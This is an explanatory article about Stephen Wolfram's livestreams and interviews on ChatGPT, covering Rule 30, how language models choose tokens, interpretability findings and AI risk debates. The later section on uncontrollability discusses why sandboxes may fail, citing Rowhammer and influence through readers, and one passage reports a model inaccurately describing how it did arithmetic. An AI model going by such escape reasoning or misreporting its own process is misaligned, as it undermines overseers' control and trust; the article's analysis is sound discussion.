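# Stephen Wolfram's livestreams and podcast appearances on ChatGPT and AI

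## How the livestreams and interviews work, and whom they reach

Stephen Wolfram, a physicist and computer scientist who runs the software company Wolfram Research, has explained ChatGPT and answered questions about artificial intelligence in public livestreams since early 2023. He has also given long interviews on the same themes. Born in London in 1959, he earned a doctorate in particle physics at Caltech in 1980, at twenty, and soon turned to studying very simple computer programs. In his book *A New Kind of Science* (2002), he argued that such programs explain complexity in nature better than traditional mathematics. Critics said that he took credit for other people's work and drew conclusions he lacked evidence for. Wolfram Research, which he founded in 1987, sells Mathematica, a program for technical computing, and the language its users write in. It also runs a question-answering website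 with free and paid versions.

A few terms recur in what Wolfram says about AI. A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained on large amounts of text to continue a text; the models behind ChatGPT are the best known. It reads and writes in tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. The Wolfram Language is his company's programming language, which he calls a computational language because it also represents facts about the world, such as data on cities. Wolfram|Alpha answers questions by computing from curated data. An LLM can send a calculation to either of them and get back an exact result. On 31 October 2025 Wolfram told viewers he would like to think that his company's technology was the best thing an LLM could call on for computation, "by a rather large margin". He may be right, but he has a commercial interest in describing what LLMs can't do alone, because those limits create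 demand for his company's products.

### Computational irreducibility and Rule 30

Wolfram's idea of computational irreducibility, which is much older than ChatGPT, also gives him a scientific reason to think that LLMs need outside help. A process is computationally irreducible if the only way to find its outcome is to carry out each step, even when all its rules are known. His favourite example is Rule 30, a program small enough to run with a pencil.

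Rule 30 works on a row of cells, each white (0) or black (1). Every cell in the next row depends on the three cells above it: the new cell is left XOR (centre OR right). OR gives 1 if at least one of its two inputs is 1, and XOR gives 1 if its two inputs differ. A single black cell, with white cells stretching away on both sides, grows like this:

```
   1
  111
 11001
1101111
```

The cell in the middle of the third row has three 1s above it, so centre OR right gives 1, and 1 XOR 1 gives 0. At the right-hand end of that row, the cells above are 1, 0 and 0, so centre OR right gives 0, and 1 XOR 0 gives 1. As the pattern grows, its left side shows some regularity and much of the rest looks random. The middle column, read downwards, begins 1, 1, 0, 1. Wolfram (2019) reported in *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes* that this column had not become periodic in its first billion steps.

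Finding the millionth cell of that column directly means filling in the rows above it, which takes about a trillion cell updates because the work grows as the square of the number of rows. A close relative of the rule shows what a shortcut would look like. If p, q and r are the left, centre and right cells, Rule 30 amounts to adding p + q + r + qr and keeping only whether the total is odd or even. Without the product qr, it becomes Rule 150, whose pattern is regular and nested. The nth cell of the column next to Rule 150's centre depends only on whether n, written in binary, ends in an odd or even number of zeros, so finding the millionth cell means looking at twenty digits.

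Nobody has found anything of the kind for Rule 30. Composing the rule with itself gives longer and longer expressions that don't appear to simplify. Wolfram also looked for a neural network that could predict the column, but by 2019 he had made no progress.

None of this proves that no shortcut exists. In 2019 Wolfram offered $30,000 in prizes for three questions about the centre column. The third is whether computing its nth cell takes at least on the order of n steps, and he wrote only that he strongly suspected it does. Wolfram · Collatz · Mahler's *Rule 30*, a page on an amateur mathematics site, listed all three questions as open in October 2026. Recent work has made more progress on the pattern's diagonals than on its centre column. Nersissian (2026), in *Diagonal Periods and Newton Supports of Rules 30, 86 and 135*, proved that the repeat lengths of the diagonals grow without limit,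 but noted that the theorems do not determine how the centre column behaves. *Diagonal Bases and Diagonal Periods of Elementary Cellular Automata* (2026) also gives no lower bound on the work needed to compute a centre cell.

Natal and Al-saadi (2024), in *Fast Simulation of Cellular Automata by Self-Composition*, achieved a small saving by merging several steps of a rule into one larger rule, which cuts the work from about n² to about n² divided by the logarithm of n. The method needs much more memory, however. They estimate that a merged rule covering 27 steps at once would fill 4.5 petabytes and would have to run for some sixty years to overtake a well-optimised ordinary simulation. The result is consistent with Wolfram's 2019 prediction that somebody would get a little below n². But irreducibility for Rule 30 itself remains a conjecture, supported by many failed attempts to find a shortcut,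 and on stream he relies on the general idea more confidently than that evidence warrants.

### The shows

Wolfram began by streaming his own company's meetings. He had spent about fifteen years designing products in live discussion with colleagues, which he called "thinking in public" in 2017, and within a couple of months he had put more than 40 hours of these discussions online. The company explained in *-e^iπ to Watch* (2024), part of a series on video channels by the mathematics blog The Aperiodical, that streaming gives staff an immediate recording, lets users comment during the meeting, and brings in some viewers worth recruiting. Wolfram's Twitch channel also invites viewers to help name new functions.

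The question sessions came later. During the pandemic Wolfram wanted to reach students, so he started a science series for children "and others", and then added one on business and managing one's life. He also has separate series on the history of science and the future of science. Streams on the channel average an hour and a quarter. The right-hand figures below come from the official catalogue, Stephen Wolfram Livestreams, as of 18 June 2026, and the others come from the same catalogue as of early May 2024.

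| Series | May 2024 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Science and technology, for children and others | 144 | 168 |
| History of science and technology | 72 | 103 |
| Future of science and technology | 19 | 56 |
| Business, innovation and managing life | 67 | 99 |
| Live software-design meetings | 794 | 990 |
| Research working sessions | 93 | 93 |
| Podcast recordings | 352 | 536 |

The podcast row overlaps with the others because the podcast consists of selected recordings from them. Design meetings outnumber sessions of the four question series combined by more than two to one, so someone who drops in at random will probably see a design meeting. The series on the future has nearly tripled in size. The series for children, which the catalogue describes as weekly, grew by only 24 sessions in about 25 months.

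Viewers ask about AI in all four question series. One viewer of *Science & Technology Q&A for Kids & Others* asked whether "a Stephen bot" was generating the stream in real time. Another, in *Future of Science & Technology Q&A*, asked how to reduce the false statements that LLMs make up. Wolfram reads each question aloud, usually with the sender's first name, and answers without a script. His answers run long. In *Business, Innovation, and Managing Life (July 17, 2024)*, the first took more than fourteen minutes and the second more than ten.

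Sessions stream live on Twitch, and the recordings then go up on YouTube, often with timestamps for each answer so that people can find or share a single excerpt, and sometimes with a question form for those who missed the session. The audio follows on Wolfram Research's *The Stephen Wolfram Podcast*, where the session of 31 October 2025 appeared on 19 November and that of 2 January 2026 on 25 January. The wait used to be much longer, and Wolfram Research did not release a session from 3 November 2023 until May 2024.

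The company also posts rough transcripts. One has "Joseph's injunctions" where Wolfram plainly meant Josephson junctions, which are superconducting components, and another has "lemurs" for lemmas. An odd word in a quotation from the streams may therefore be a transcription error.

Wolfram reads his new essays aloud on stream and then takes questions. His early essay on ChatGPT became a short book, *What Is ChatGPT Doing ... and Why Does It Work?* (Wolfram Media, 2023, 112 pages), which also includes a second piece about connecting ChatGPT to Wolfram|Alpha. His company ran a free online *Daily Study Group* on the book for an hour a day over five days, with an instructor, polls and a certificate of attendance. The company later offered a six-hour recorded course with the same title as the book, for people with no technical background.

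On Wolfram's own question streams, viewers who disagree can type a comment or send in another question, but he decides what to take up, and there is no interviewer to argue with him. A guest interview, such as the Lex Fridman podcast of May 2023, adds someone who can object, ask what he meant and bring him back to the point. It also reaches the host's audience as well as his own. Interviews are better for seeing how his views hold up when challenged, though the streams show more clearly which ones he repeats over the years. In 2026 he also began a series of recorded conversations with philosophers, starting with Mark Jago in March, which falls somewhere between the two formats.

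### Audience figures

Public audience figures are patchy and vary widely. The February 2023 livestream on ChatGPT is the outlier. A mirror copy of its YouTube page, Wolfram Research's *What is ChatGPT doing...and why does it work?* (2023), showed 2,149,941 views on 5 May 2024. At about the same time, the design meetings drew a few hundred views each on Twitch. Wolfram's *Live CEOing Ep 798* had 243 views on 3 May 2024 and 290 three days later, and the earlier *Live CEOing Ep 790* had 212 in late April. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the YouTube video had been up for over a year, while the Twitch recordings were new and on a smaller site. Apple's listing of Wolfram Research's *The Stephen Wolfram Podcast* showed 540 episodes in May 2026 but no listener numbers.

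Two million views is a lot for a lecture of more than three hours, but the count doesn't show how many people chose the video or kept watching. Automatic playback probably accounts for some of the views. One commenter had fallen asleep with YouTube on and found the lecture playing, and another guessed that the same had happened to everyone. Other commenters clearly did watch it. One took several days to finish, and another said they had learned more in those three hours than in months of other videos.

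Even a perfect count of attentive viewers would not show whether Wolfram persuaded them or they already agreed with him. It would also miss everyone who came across his explanation in the book or in someone else's retelling. *What is ChatGPT Doing and Why Does it Work?*, a page in the course directory Class Central, lists the recording as a free course and describes it as an unscripted question session, although the questions start only after two hours and forty-one minutes.

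### One question, asked twice

A viewer named Gary asked on 31 October 2025, and again on 2 January 2026, whether the law should require a label, such as a watermark, on AI-generated pictures and videos. Wolfram answered from scratch both times, and in January he did not mention having answered the question before. Comparing the two answers offers a small test of how consistent his unscripted views are.

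Wolfram's main objection did not change. He called the proposal "an incredible can of worms" in October and a "slippery and hopeless slope" in January (Wolfram, 2026). Both times he started with red-eye removal, the old correction for flash photographs. Today's cameras adjust every picture by methods that could be called AI. A video filter that improves somebody's looks goes further, and one that adds horns goes further still. He sees no natural place on that scale to draw the line between a photograph and an AI picture. In January he added the case of a person whose movements drive an animated dragon's head, where the performance is human but the image is not.

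This proves less than he wants it to, because laws often draw lines across sliding scales. He gave an example himself in October, to show how messy labels get. There are rules for when a seller may advertise a product as "made in France", even though the materials may come from anywhere, and sellers manage to work with those rules.

In his October answer, Wolfram then suggested two possible ways to draw the line, without committing to either. The first depends on how much information went into the picture. A camera supplies perhaps ten million pixels and a prompt two sentences of text, so a picture made from a prompt alone might count as a different sort of thing. The second depends on what viewers expect. They don't take the decorative picture at the top of a blog section for a record of events, but they do expect a news photograph of a handshake to show one that took place.

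In January he made a more definite proposal, to apply trademark law's test for logos, whether people are likely to confuse one with another, to human likenesses. If viewers could reasonably mistake a generated or face-swapped figure for a particular real person, the law could require a label. He thought such a rule would be "reasonable and enforceable". He still considered a general AI label hopeless, at least for images. Text seemed easier to him, because a spell checker changes so little that one could ignore it.

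The exception for real people is the best idea in either answer, and it grows out of October's point about expectations. It replaces the hard question of how somebody made an image with the question of whom the image would mislead. But it leaves a gap, because a fake video of a flood with nobody recognisable in it would need no label. For news footage, Wolfram turned instead to proof of origin. Cameras would sign each recording with its place and time, and a blockchain, a shared public ledger, would fix a date by which the file must already have existed. He claimed no more than that for the ledger, which would also accept a generated video. In October he also admitted that he had expected such schemes to take off a few years earlier and that they mostly hadn't, but he left this caution out in January.

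## The February 2023 livestream on how ChatGPT works

On 17 February 2023 Wolfram spent a little over three hours explaining ChatGPT live on Twitch. He lectured from an essay with the same title, *What Is ChatGPT Doing … and Why Does It Work?*, which he had published three days earlier. A viewer's timestamps under Wolfram Research's recording follow the essay almost topic by topic, except that computational irreducibility comes at the end of the talk rather than midway through. He spent about two hours on how the system works, which was largely standard material, and under half an hour on why it works, where he presented most of his own ideas.

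### Choosing the next token

According to Wolfram, ChatGPT is basically trying to produce a "reasonable continuation" of the text so far, meaning what one might expect a person to write, given what people have written on billions of webpages. At each step, the network assigns a probability to every token in a vocabulary of about 50,000. The program picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the network again on the longer text.

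Wolfram's example is the unfinished sentence "The best thing about AI is its ability to". He ran it through GPT-2, a 2019 model from ChatGPT's developer, OpenAI, that is small enough to run on a desktop computer. His essay lists the five most likely next words as "learn" (4.5%), "predict" (3.5%), "make" (3.2%), "understand" (3.1%) and "do" (2.9%).

Always picking the highest-ranked word produces flat text that soon starts to repeat itself. Picking lower-ranked words now and then makes the text livelier. Wolfram called this "voodoo" because people had found that it worked but had no theory of why.

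The temperature setting, T, controls how often the lower-ranked words come up. The program raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. At T = 1 nothing changes. At T = 0 the top word takes everything, and *DailyDilemmas*, a 2024 study of the values that LLMs express, used that setting because it needed accuracy more than variety, as *DailyDilemmas* (2024) explains. Here is what the formula does to Wolfram's five words if the choice is among them alone:

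| Next word | Listed probability | T = 1 | T = 0.8 | T = 0.2 | T = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| learn | 4.5% | 26% | 28% | 58% | 100% |
| predict | 3.5% | 20% | 20% | 16% | 0% |
| make | 3.2% | 19% | 18% | 10% | 0% |
| understand | 3.1% | 18% | 17% | 9% | 0% |
| do | 2.9% | 17% | 16% | 6% | 0% |

Wolfram gives 0.8 as the best temperature for essays. That setting hardly changes the probabilities of these five words, but it matters more for the thousands of less likely ones. The top five together have only 17.2% of the probability, so the program usually picks something else. A word with a probability of 0.01% is 450 times less likely than "learn" at T = 1, and about 2,070 times less likely at T = 0.8. Slightly lowering the temperature removes many of the odd choices, each of which would have become part of the text the model had to continue.

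### Where the probabilities come from

The simplest way to generate text would be to count how often letters or words occur together. In English a "q" nearly always comes before a "u", and counts of letter pairs are enough to generate strings that look faintly like English. Wolfram then tried the same with words, but there is too little text for the method to work. With 40,000 common words there are 1.6 billion possible pairs and 64 trillion possible triples. He estimated that there were a few hundred billion words on the web and perhaps another hundred billion in digitised books, so even if no triple occurred twice, the text could contain less than one per cent of them. For runs of twenty words, the possibilities outnumber the particles in the universe. Almost every sentence is new, and counts can't show how likely a sequence is if nobody has written it before.

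The program needs a model that can estimate probabilities for unseen sequences, and ChatGPT uses a neural network for this. Each artificial neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds them up with a constant, and applies a simple function to the total. The function Wolfram described replaces negative totals with zero. A neuron with weights 2 and −1 and constant −1 turns the inputs 3 and 1 into 4, and the inputs 1 and 3 into 0. The version of ChatGPT he described has 175 billion weights.

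*Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped* describes how training sets the weights. They start out random, the model predicts the next word at each position in a text, and the training program adjusts the weights so that the word that actually came next would get a higher probability. Wolfram demonstrated the measure of error, called the "loss", with squared differences, which suit his small numerical examples. Language models normally use minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct word. If "learn" was correct and had a probability of 4.5%, the loss is 3.1, and doubling that probability would reduce the loss to 2.4.

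The program repeatedly uses calculus to find and make the small changes to the weights that reduce the loss fastest. Wolfram compared this to water running down a mountain, which may get stuck in a lake partway down. Somewhat surprisingly, having billions of weights helps, because there are more directions in which to get out of the lake.

The network must first turn words into numbers. It represents each token with an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that words used in similar ways get similar lists. "Alligator" and "crocodile" appear in similar sentences, so their embeddings are close together, while those of "turnip" and "eagle" are far apart. Each embedding had 768 numbers in GPT-2 and 12,288 in the GPT-3 network behind ChatGPT. The network adds a second list that encodes the token's position in the text. Wolfram admitted that he knew of no particular science behind adding the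 two lists. He explained this choice, like much of the design, by saying that somebody had tried it and it worked.

Attention then lets each position use information from earlier ones. In "The keys that I left in the car", the next verb has to agree with "keys", which a count of neighbouring words would miss. An attention head, one small unit of the network, gives every earlier position a weight and blends their numbers in those proportions. Wolfram showed pictures of these weights but skipped how the head computes them. The head computes one list of numbers from the current position and another from each earlier position, and the more closely the two match, the larger the weight. GPT-3 has 96 layers with 96 heads in each, and every head works on its own 128 of the 12,288 numbers. The only loop in the process is through the text, where each new token becomes part of the next input.

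A network trained only this way tends to drift off topic in longer pieces. OpenAI therefore had people rate its answers, trained a second network to predict the ratings, and used those predictions to tune the first. When a viewer asked how ChatGPT avoided controversial topics, Wolfram credited this step, possibly together with a list of sensitive words.

### Semantic grammar and Aristotle

None of this explains why ChatGPT produces sensible prose. Wolfram's answer is that language is "at a fundamental level somehow simpler than it seems". Syntax accounts for part of that simplicity, but "Inquisitive electrons eat blue theories for fish" has correct syntax and no meaning. He supposes that language also has a semantic grammar, a set of rules for which kinds of things can go together. One rule might be that objects can move, where an object is anything that keeps its identity wherever it is.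 The rules would allow "The elephant traveled to the Moon", because they would not determine whether a sentence is true.

Wolfram believes that training has already given ChatGPT an implicit version of such a grammar, and that people could write an explicit one in a computational language. His own language could represent "two pounds of apples", but it could not yet represent the "I bought" in "I bought two pounds of apples".

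Wolfram uses the comparison with Aristotle to make this plausible. Aristotle noticed that an argument of the form "all X are Y, this is not Y, so it is not an X" holds up whatever it is about. Wolfram imagines him finding the pattern by going through many examples of rhetoric, much as a network goes through the web, though he admits that the picture is whimsical. Logicians took another two thousand years to turn such patterns into a formal system on which engineers could build computers, and Wolfram expects semantic grammar to develop in the same way.

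The analogy leaves out how Aristotle chose among the patterns. "All X are Y, this is Y, so it is an X" is a common fallacy in rhetoric, and a system that learned only what speakers tend to say would learn it along with the valid form. Aristotle kept the forms that never lead from true statements to a false one. He also wrote them down so that others could check them, and ChatGPT's success provides nothing comparable to check.

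ChatGPT can write fluent text about things nobody has written before, which shows that language contains regularities well beyond counts of neighbouring words and that a finite network can learn them through training. It doesn't establish Wolfram's further hypothesis that these regularities come down to fairly simple rules a person could read. A network might need billions of weights precisely because no short list of rules would be enough.

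Wolfram's essay contains some awkward evidence on this. He trained a small transformer, the type of network that uses attention, on sequences of correctly balanced brackets, a language whose whole grammar can be stated in one sentence. After about ten million examples, it did well on short sequences, but in one case it gave a 15% probability to a closing bracket that would have been illegal, and it failed on longer sequences. A network can evidently get most cases right without having learned the rule. Wolfram fairly pointed out that English offers more local hints than brackets do, but those hints also make it riskier to infer a hidden grammar from fluent output.

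He also remarked that ChatGPT had roughly one weight for every word of its training text, which is very little compression for something supposedly simple. Later models fit the claim of simplicity better. Meta trained the smaller Llama 3 model (2024), which has 8 billion weights, on about 15 trillion tokens, or nearly 2,000 tokens per weight, and it is a better model than GPT-3. So the regularities in language take up far less room than the 2023 figures suggested, though 8 billion weights is still far larger than a grammar.

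Wolfram was wrong to write that little had happened in this field since Aristotle. Katz and Fodor (1963), in *The Structure of a Semantic Theory*, had already proposed rules for which word meanings can combine. Douglas Lenat's Cyc project, which began recording common-sense knowledge by hand in 1984, grew to tens of millions of statements. Cyc covered facts as well as meaningfulness, so the comparison is imperfect, but its growth suggests that the list of rules may be long.

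A fair test would start with somebody writing the grammar. They would fix the categories and rules, use them to sort new sentences into meaningful and meaningless, and compare the results with an LLM's, using human judgments as the standard. The most informative measurement would be how many rules each additional subject requires. If the total levels off, Wolfram is right about something important, but if cooking, law and gossip each need thousands more, meaning isn't as simple as he suggests. Metaphor would be the hardest part, since a children's book could easily describe electrons as inquisitive. One viewer asked whether constructed languages like Esperanto would suit the approach better. That might be a sensible place to start, though Esperanto simplifies word forms and syntax much more than meaning.

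### Whether "one word at a time" misleads

Wolfram's opening description spread more widely than the rest of his explanation. The philosophy paper *Authorship and ChatGPT* repeats his "reasonable continuation" account almost word for word. Physics Forums' *Why ChatGPT Is Not Reliable* credits him with showing that ChatGPT makes no use of meaning and works from "relative word frequencies in its training data". That is close to the opposite of what he said. He spent a good part of the talk showing that word frequencies could not be enough, and he described ChatGPT as looking for text that in some sense matches in meaning. But he is partly responsible for the misreading, because he gave the short description in the first minutes and corrected it only much later.

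A better objection is that training a network to predict the next word doesn't settle how much goes on inside it, or limit how clever its predictions have to be. *The idea that ChatGPT is simply “predicting” the next word* points out that accounts for the general public blur this training with whatever the trained network does when it writes. *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* gives an extreme example of how hard prediction can be. Some text on the internet consists of scrambled codes followed by the passwords that produced them, and predicting the password from the code would require breaking the code. The results section of a scientific paper is a milder example, since predicting it well takes some grasp of the experiment.

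In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey, Wes Gurnee, Emmanuel Ameisen and colleagues examined the internal activity of Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku as it completed a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Before the model had written any of the second line, they found activity representing "rabbit" and "habit", two candidates for its last word. When they suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". When they put in "green" instead, it wrote a line leading up to "green". The model had picked a word to end on and then chosen the earlier words to fit it.

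This fits the mechanism Wolfram described. The model still produced one token at a time with no loop inside the network, and attention let later positions read what the network had computed at the line break. But he also said that every iteration of the loop through the text is visible as a token, and that detail is wrong, because the candidate rhyme was already shaping the line without appearing anywhere in the text.

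The way LLMs are trained has changed more than the way they generate text. *Evaluating GPT- and Reasoning-based Large Language Models on Physics Olympiad Problems* (2025) still describes most LLMs as sampling one token after another from a probability distribution. For reasoning models, though, developers add reinforcement learning, in which the model writes out long working and gets a reward when the final answer is correct. The Chinese company DeepSeek-AI reported in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) that this kind of training alone raised a model's score on a hard mathematics competition from 15.6% to 71%. Such a model's probabilities favour whatever tends to lead to a correct answer, rather than estimating what somebody on the web would have written next, so they no longer fit Wolfram's sense of a "reasonable continuation". The human ratings used in 2023 had already begun to shift models' probabilities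 away from that estimate, but Wolfram treated them as a finishing touch.

Still, the original training continues to affect how well models perform. *Embers of autoregression* found that GPT-4 decoded a simple cipher correctly 51% of the time when the answer was a likely sentence and only 13% of the time when it was an unlikely one, though the decoding steps are the same. McCoy, Yao, Friedman and colleagues (2024) repeated such tests on o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, which did much better overall but still did better when the answer was likely. Wolfram's phrase remains a good description of how text comes out of an LLM, but it always understated what happens before each token comes out.

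### Lumps of irreducible computation

In 2023 Wolfram left open why nobody could explain how a network recognises a cat. The process might be computationally irreducible, so that the only full account was to trace every step, or people might not have "figured out the science". By October 2025 he leaned much more towards irreducibility, and he repeated this view in April 2026. He said that trained networks contain "lumps" of irreducible computation and that there is no human narrative of what those lumps do.

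The idea goes back to his 2024 essay *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?* In it, he trained very simple systems, close relatives of cellular automata, by making random changes and keeping those that did no harm. The systems learned their tasks, but he could find no mechanism in them that an engineer would recognise. He compared training to building a wall from rocks lying around, where the builder looks for rocks that happen to fit and nobody can give a reason for the shape of any one of them.

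This is slightly at odds with what Wolfram told viewers on 31 October 2025, that "what computes more is harder to train", because training needs small changes to have roughly foreseeable effects, and irreducible computation makes those effects hard to foresee. In 2023 he had used the same argument to conclude that networks like ChatGPT's mostly exclude irreducibility. The two views are compatible if the lumps are small and training only has to fit them together, but he would need to say how small.

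The lumps also weaken the case for looking for semantic grammar inside ChatGPT. Language could follow simple rules even if the network follows them by means nobody can describe, just as a wall of odd rocks can have a straight face. In that case, examining the network's internals would not reveal the grammar. Wolfram had already tried a version of this search in February 2023, when he plotted the path a text takes through embedding space and looked for "semantic laws of motion". After forty steps the picture was, in his words, "a mess", and he wondered whether he was using the wrong variables.

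He probably was. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly, Marcus and colleagues (2024) found millions of directions inside Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet that correspond to recognisable things, such as the Golden Gate Bridge or errors in computer code. Turning one up or down changed what the model wrote in the expected way. These directions give researchers a vocabulary for the network's insides, which Wolfram lacked, but a vocabulary with millions of entries is far from the compact set of laws he hoped for.

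Some computations inside networks do have a narrative that humans can follow. *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nanda, Chan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2023) analyzed a small transformer that had learned to add numbers on a clock face with 113 hours. The transformer converted the numbers into rotations and combined them using identities from school trigonometry, though its weights had looked meaningless at first. In the 2025 work on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Lindsey and colleagues traced how the model added 36 and 59. One path estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out the last digit exactly, together giving 95. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described carrying the one, which was not the method it had used.

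These successes cover a small part of what large models do. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from their method for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even for those prompts they captured only a fraction of the mechanism.

Wolfram could fairly say that he expected this, but the difficulty may just be a matter of size. Even if a machine's billion parts were all comprehensible, an explanation of the whole would be far too long to read. That would frustrate researchers in much the same way as irreducibility, which means that no explanation is shorter than running the system. Nobody has proved irreducibility even for Rule 30, so a proof for a piece of a language model is unlikely soon. Explaining a piece that looked hopeless, as happened with the clock arithmetic, can weaken the claim, but failing to explain one does little to confirm it.

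Small networks offer the best chance of testing whether size is the obstacle or Wolfram is right, because researchers can examine every weight. If size is the obstacle, patient work should eventually explain nearly all of a small network, but if Wolfram is right, some of it should remain unexplained whatever tools people use. His own 2024 systems are candidates for this test, and it would be worth having someone else try to explain them.

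## Interviews on AI's dangers and the human future, 2023 to 2026

On 9 May 2023 the computer scientist Lex Fridman released his fourth podcast interview with Wolfram, which ran for more than four hours. They spent about eight minutes of it on the dangers of AI. The timed outline on the episode page, Lex Fridman Podcast's *Stephen Wolfram*, divides the conversation roughly like this:

| Topic | Minutes |
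|---|---|
| Introduction | 7 |
| ChatGPT and Wolfram's own software | 20 |
| Computation and the nature of reality | 27 |
| How ChatGPT works | 60 |
| Human and animal cognition | 13 |
| Dangers of AI | 8 |
| Nature of truth | 21 |
| Future of education | 36 |
| Consciousness | 9 |
| Physics (heat, entropy and observers) | 53 |

About six weeks earlier, Fridman had talked for over three hours with Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known advocate of the view that advanced AI will kill everyone, so the subject was fresh in his mind. Wolfram's brief answer relied on irreducibility, an idea he still used in 2026, and on what he had said about his own software earlier in the interview.

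### Shallow and deep computation

Wolfram described ChatGPT's computation as "wide and shallow" and his own software's as deep. ChatGPT learned from about a trillion words of web text, which makes it wide, according to TwinMind's *Stephen Wolfram*, an automatic summary of the episode. It is shallow because it does only a modest amount of work on each token. The Wolfram Language can compute for as many steps as a question takes.

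Rule 30 illustrates the difference. Its thousandth row depends on the 999 rows before it, so a network with GPT-3's 96 layers would have to compute more than ten rows per layer to find that row's centre cell in one pass. An ordinary program can loop through the rows, and a language model can too if it writes out each row as text, but a thousand rows contain about a million cells. The contrast therefore holds better for a single token than for a whole answer.

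From March 2023, a plugin let ChatGPT turn a user's request into a question for Wolfram|Alpha or a piece of Wolfram Language code, send it off and use the result in its reply. Wolfram|Alpha could already answer questions such as how far Los Angeles is from London, and ChatGPT added the ability to reduce a long, untidy request to something computable. ChatGPT sometimes got this only roughly right, according to Video Highlight's *Stephen Wolfram on AI's rapid progress & the "Post-Knowledge Work Era"*, an automatic summary of Wolfram's appearance on the podcast *This Week in Startups*. This is a weakness because an exact answer to a slightly wrong question looks the same as an exact answer to the right one.

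Wolfram's remedy was for people to read the code, or for the model to run it, check the result and correct its mistakes. OpenAI withdrew plugins in spring 2024 in favour of other ways to connect ChatGPT to outside software.

Wolfram's view of truth was similarly practical. Summify's *Stephen Wolfram*, another automatic summary of the Fridman episode, contrasts Wolfram|Alpha's curated facts and exact computations with the plausible but sometimes false text of an LLM. Wolfram|Alpha's approach works well for distances and populations, but it helps less when the experts who curate the facts disagree.

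The discussion of education was more than four times as long as the discussion of AI's dangers. Wolfram wanted schools to teach what he calls "computational X", which means learning to describe any subject precisely enough for a computer to help with it. With an LLM as the interface, students could use computation before they learned how it worked. He expected broad thinkers, closer to philosophers than to mechanics, to benefit most.

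Wolfram was still making much the same case in a question stream on 9 January 2026. If people will have a tool for the rest of their lives, he said, "you might as well learn how to use it". He also wanted schools to teach "AI criticism", which meant reading an AI's answers with the right amount of scepticism. But he admitted he hadn't yet tried learning a subject from an LLM himself and didn't know how well it would work, although his company had built an AI-based algebra course.

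The same stream contains a good objection to using tools before learning. When asked about an LLM that would teach only by asking questions, Wolfram replied that questions can't get the distance to the nearest star out of someone who has never come across it. Teachers have to supply some knowledge first. Similarly, a student who knows nothing about a subject has little basis for criticising an AI's answer about it.

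### From irreducibility to uncontrollability

Once a language model can write and run code, somebody has to worry about what the code might do. The usual precaution is a sandbox, a closed-off part of a computer that a program isn't supposed to be able to leave. Wolfram doubted that any sandbox was certain to hold. His argument runs as follows:

1. An AI capable enough to be really useful will do computationally irreducible work.
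2. Nobody can find out everything an irreducible system will do except by running it.
3. So nobody can guarantee that a sandbox or a set of rules will prevent every unwanted action.
4. Society therefore has to decide how much predictability to give up in return for capability.

Wolfram's claim that useful AI is computationally irreducible is hard to reconcile with his claim that ChatGPT is shallow. The first claim is much more plausible when the model can run programs, because even a tiny program like Rule 30 appears to be irreducible. By Wolfram's own account, then, much of the difficulty of predicting LLMs comes from connecting them to tools like his.

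The bigger problem is inferring "nobody can guarantee anything" from "nobody can foresee everything". Even Rule 30 allows some guarantees. Each cell affects only itself and its immediate neighbours at each step, so after a million steps from a single black cell, every cell more than a million places from the centre is certain to still be white. This limit is in effect a built-in sandbox, which the pattern can't leave however complicated it gets.

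Wolfram accepts the general principle behind this. In the Joe Walker Podcast episode *Stephen Wolfram — Constructing the Computational Paradigm*, he said that irreducibility comes with "an infinite number of pockets of computational reducibility", places where somebody can find a way to jump ahead. He would need to show that the safety of an AI system lies outside those pockets, which doesn't follow from irreducibility alone.

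Real sandboxes give him better evidence. A proof that software will contain a program assumes that the hardware behaves as described. In 2014 researchers demonstrated an attack, now called Rowhammer, in which a program changes memory it has no permission to touch by repeatedly accessing neighbouring memory. An AI in a sandbox is also useful only if somebody reads its output and acts on it, which lets it affect the outside world however secure the sandbox is.

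The trade-off between capability and predictability also isn't always as strict as he suggests. A program can search for a mathematical proof by methods that nobody can follow, and a much simpler program can then check every step, so people can rely on the result even though the search is unpredictable. There is no such check for running a company or fighting a war, so the trade-off is probably real in many of the cases that matter most.

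Wolfram also had little faith in written rules. On *This Week in Startups*, he considered having AIs behave as people aspire to behave, which raises the question of whose aspirations to use. He thought a single worldwide code for AIs might make the whole system brittle, a sensible worry because any mistake in the code would apply everywhere.

Yet Wolfram was fairly relaxed about extinction. According to Summify, he thought stories in which AI wipes everyone out were too simple for a world full of irreducible processes, and he expected an "ecosystem of AIs" instead. But many species have died out in ecosystems that no single species controlled. If irreducibility prevents engineers from guaranteeing that one AI is safe, it also prevents Wolfram from guaranteeing that an ecosystem of them will leave room for people.

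### The debate with Yudkowsky

Yudkowsky argued directly with Wolfram on the podcast Machine Learning Street Talk, in an episode released on 11 November 2024. The conversation lasted over four hours. According to the contents list in Machine Learning Street Talk's *Eliezer Yudkowsky and Stephen Wolfram on AI X-risk* (2024), they reached the problem of specifying an AI's goals only after two hours and fifty minutes. New Savanna's blog post *Yudkowsky + Wolfram on AI Risk* (2024) describes the conversation as much better than expected, but says the two men really connected only by the fourth hour.

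Yudkowsky argued that advanced AI systems would develop goals that differ from human values, threatening everyone's survival. He objects even to the phrase "AI risk". MIRI (2025), the research institute he co-founded, quoted him in its notice of the debate as saying that if an asteroid were on course to hit the Earth, "we wouldn't call that asteroid risk". The comparison shows where he and Wolfram disagree. An asteroid's path is about as reducible as anything in nature, since an astronomer can calculate where it will be next year without following it all the way there, but Wolfram doubts that anyone can do the same for AI.

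Wolfram and Yudkowsky got stuck early on the question of whether a machine can "want" anything. Wolfram suspected that using the word meant treating machines as people, when a mechanical account of what they do might be enough. Yudkowsky held that a system wants an outcome, in the sense that matters here, if it reliably steers towards it. Yudkowsky's sense is more useful for judging danger, because a guided missile is just as dangerous to the person it is chasing whether or not it has desires.

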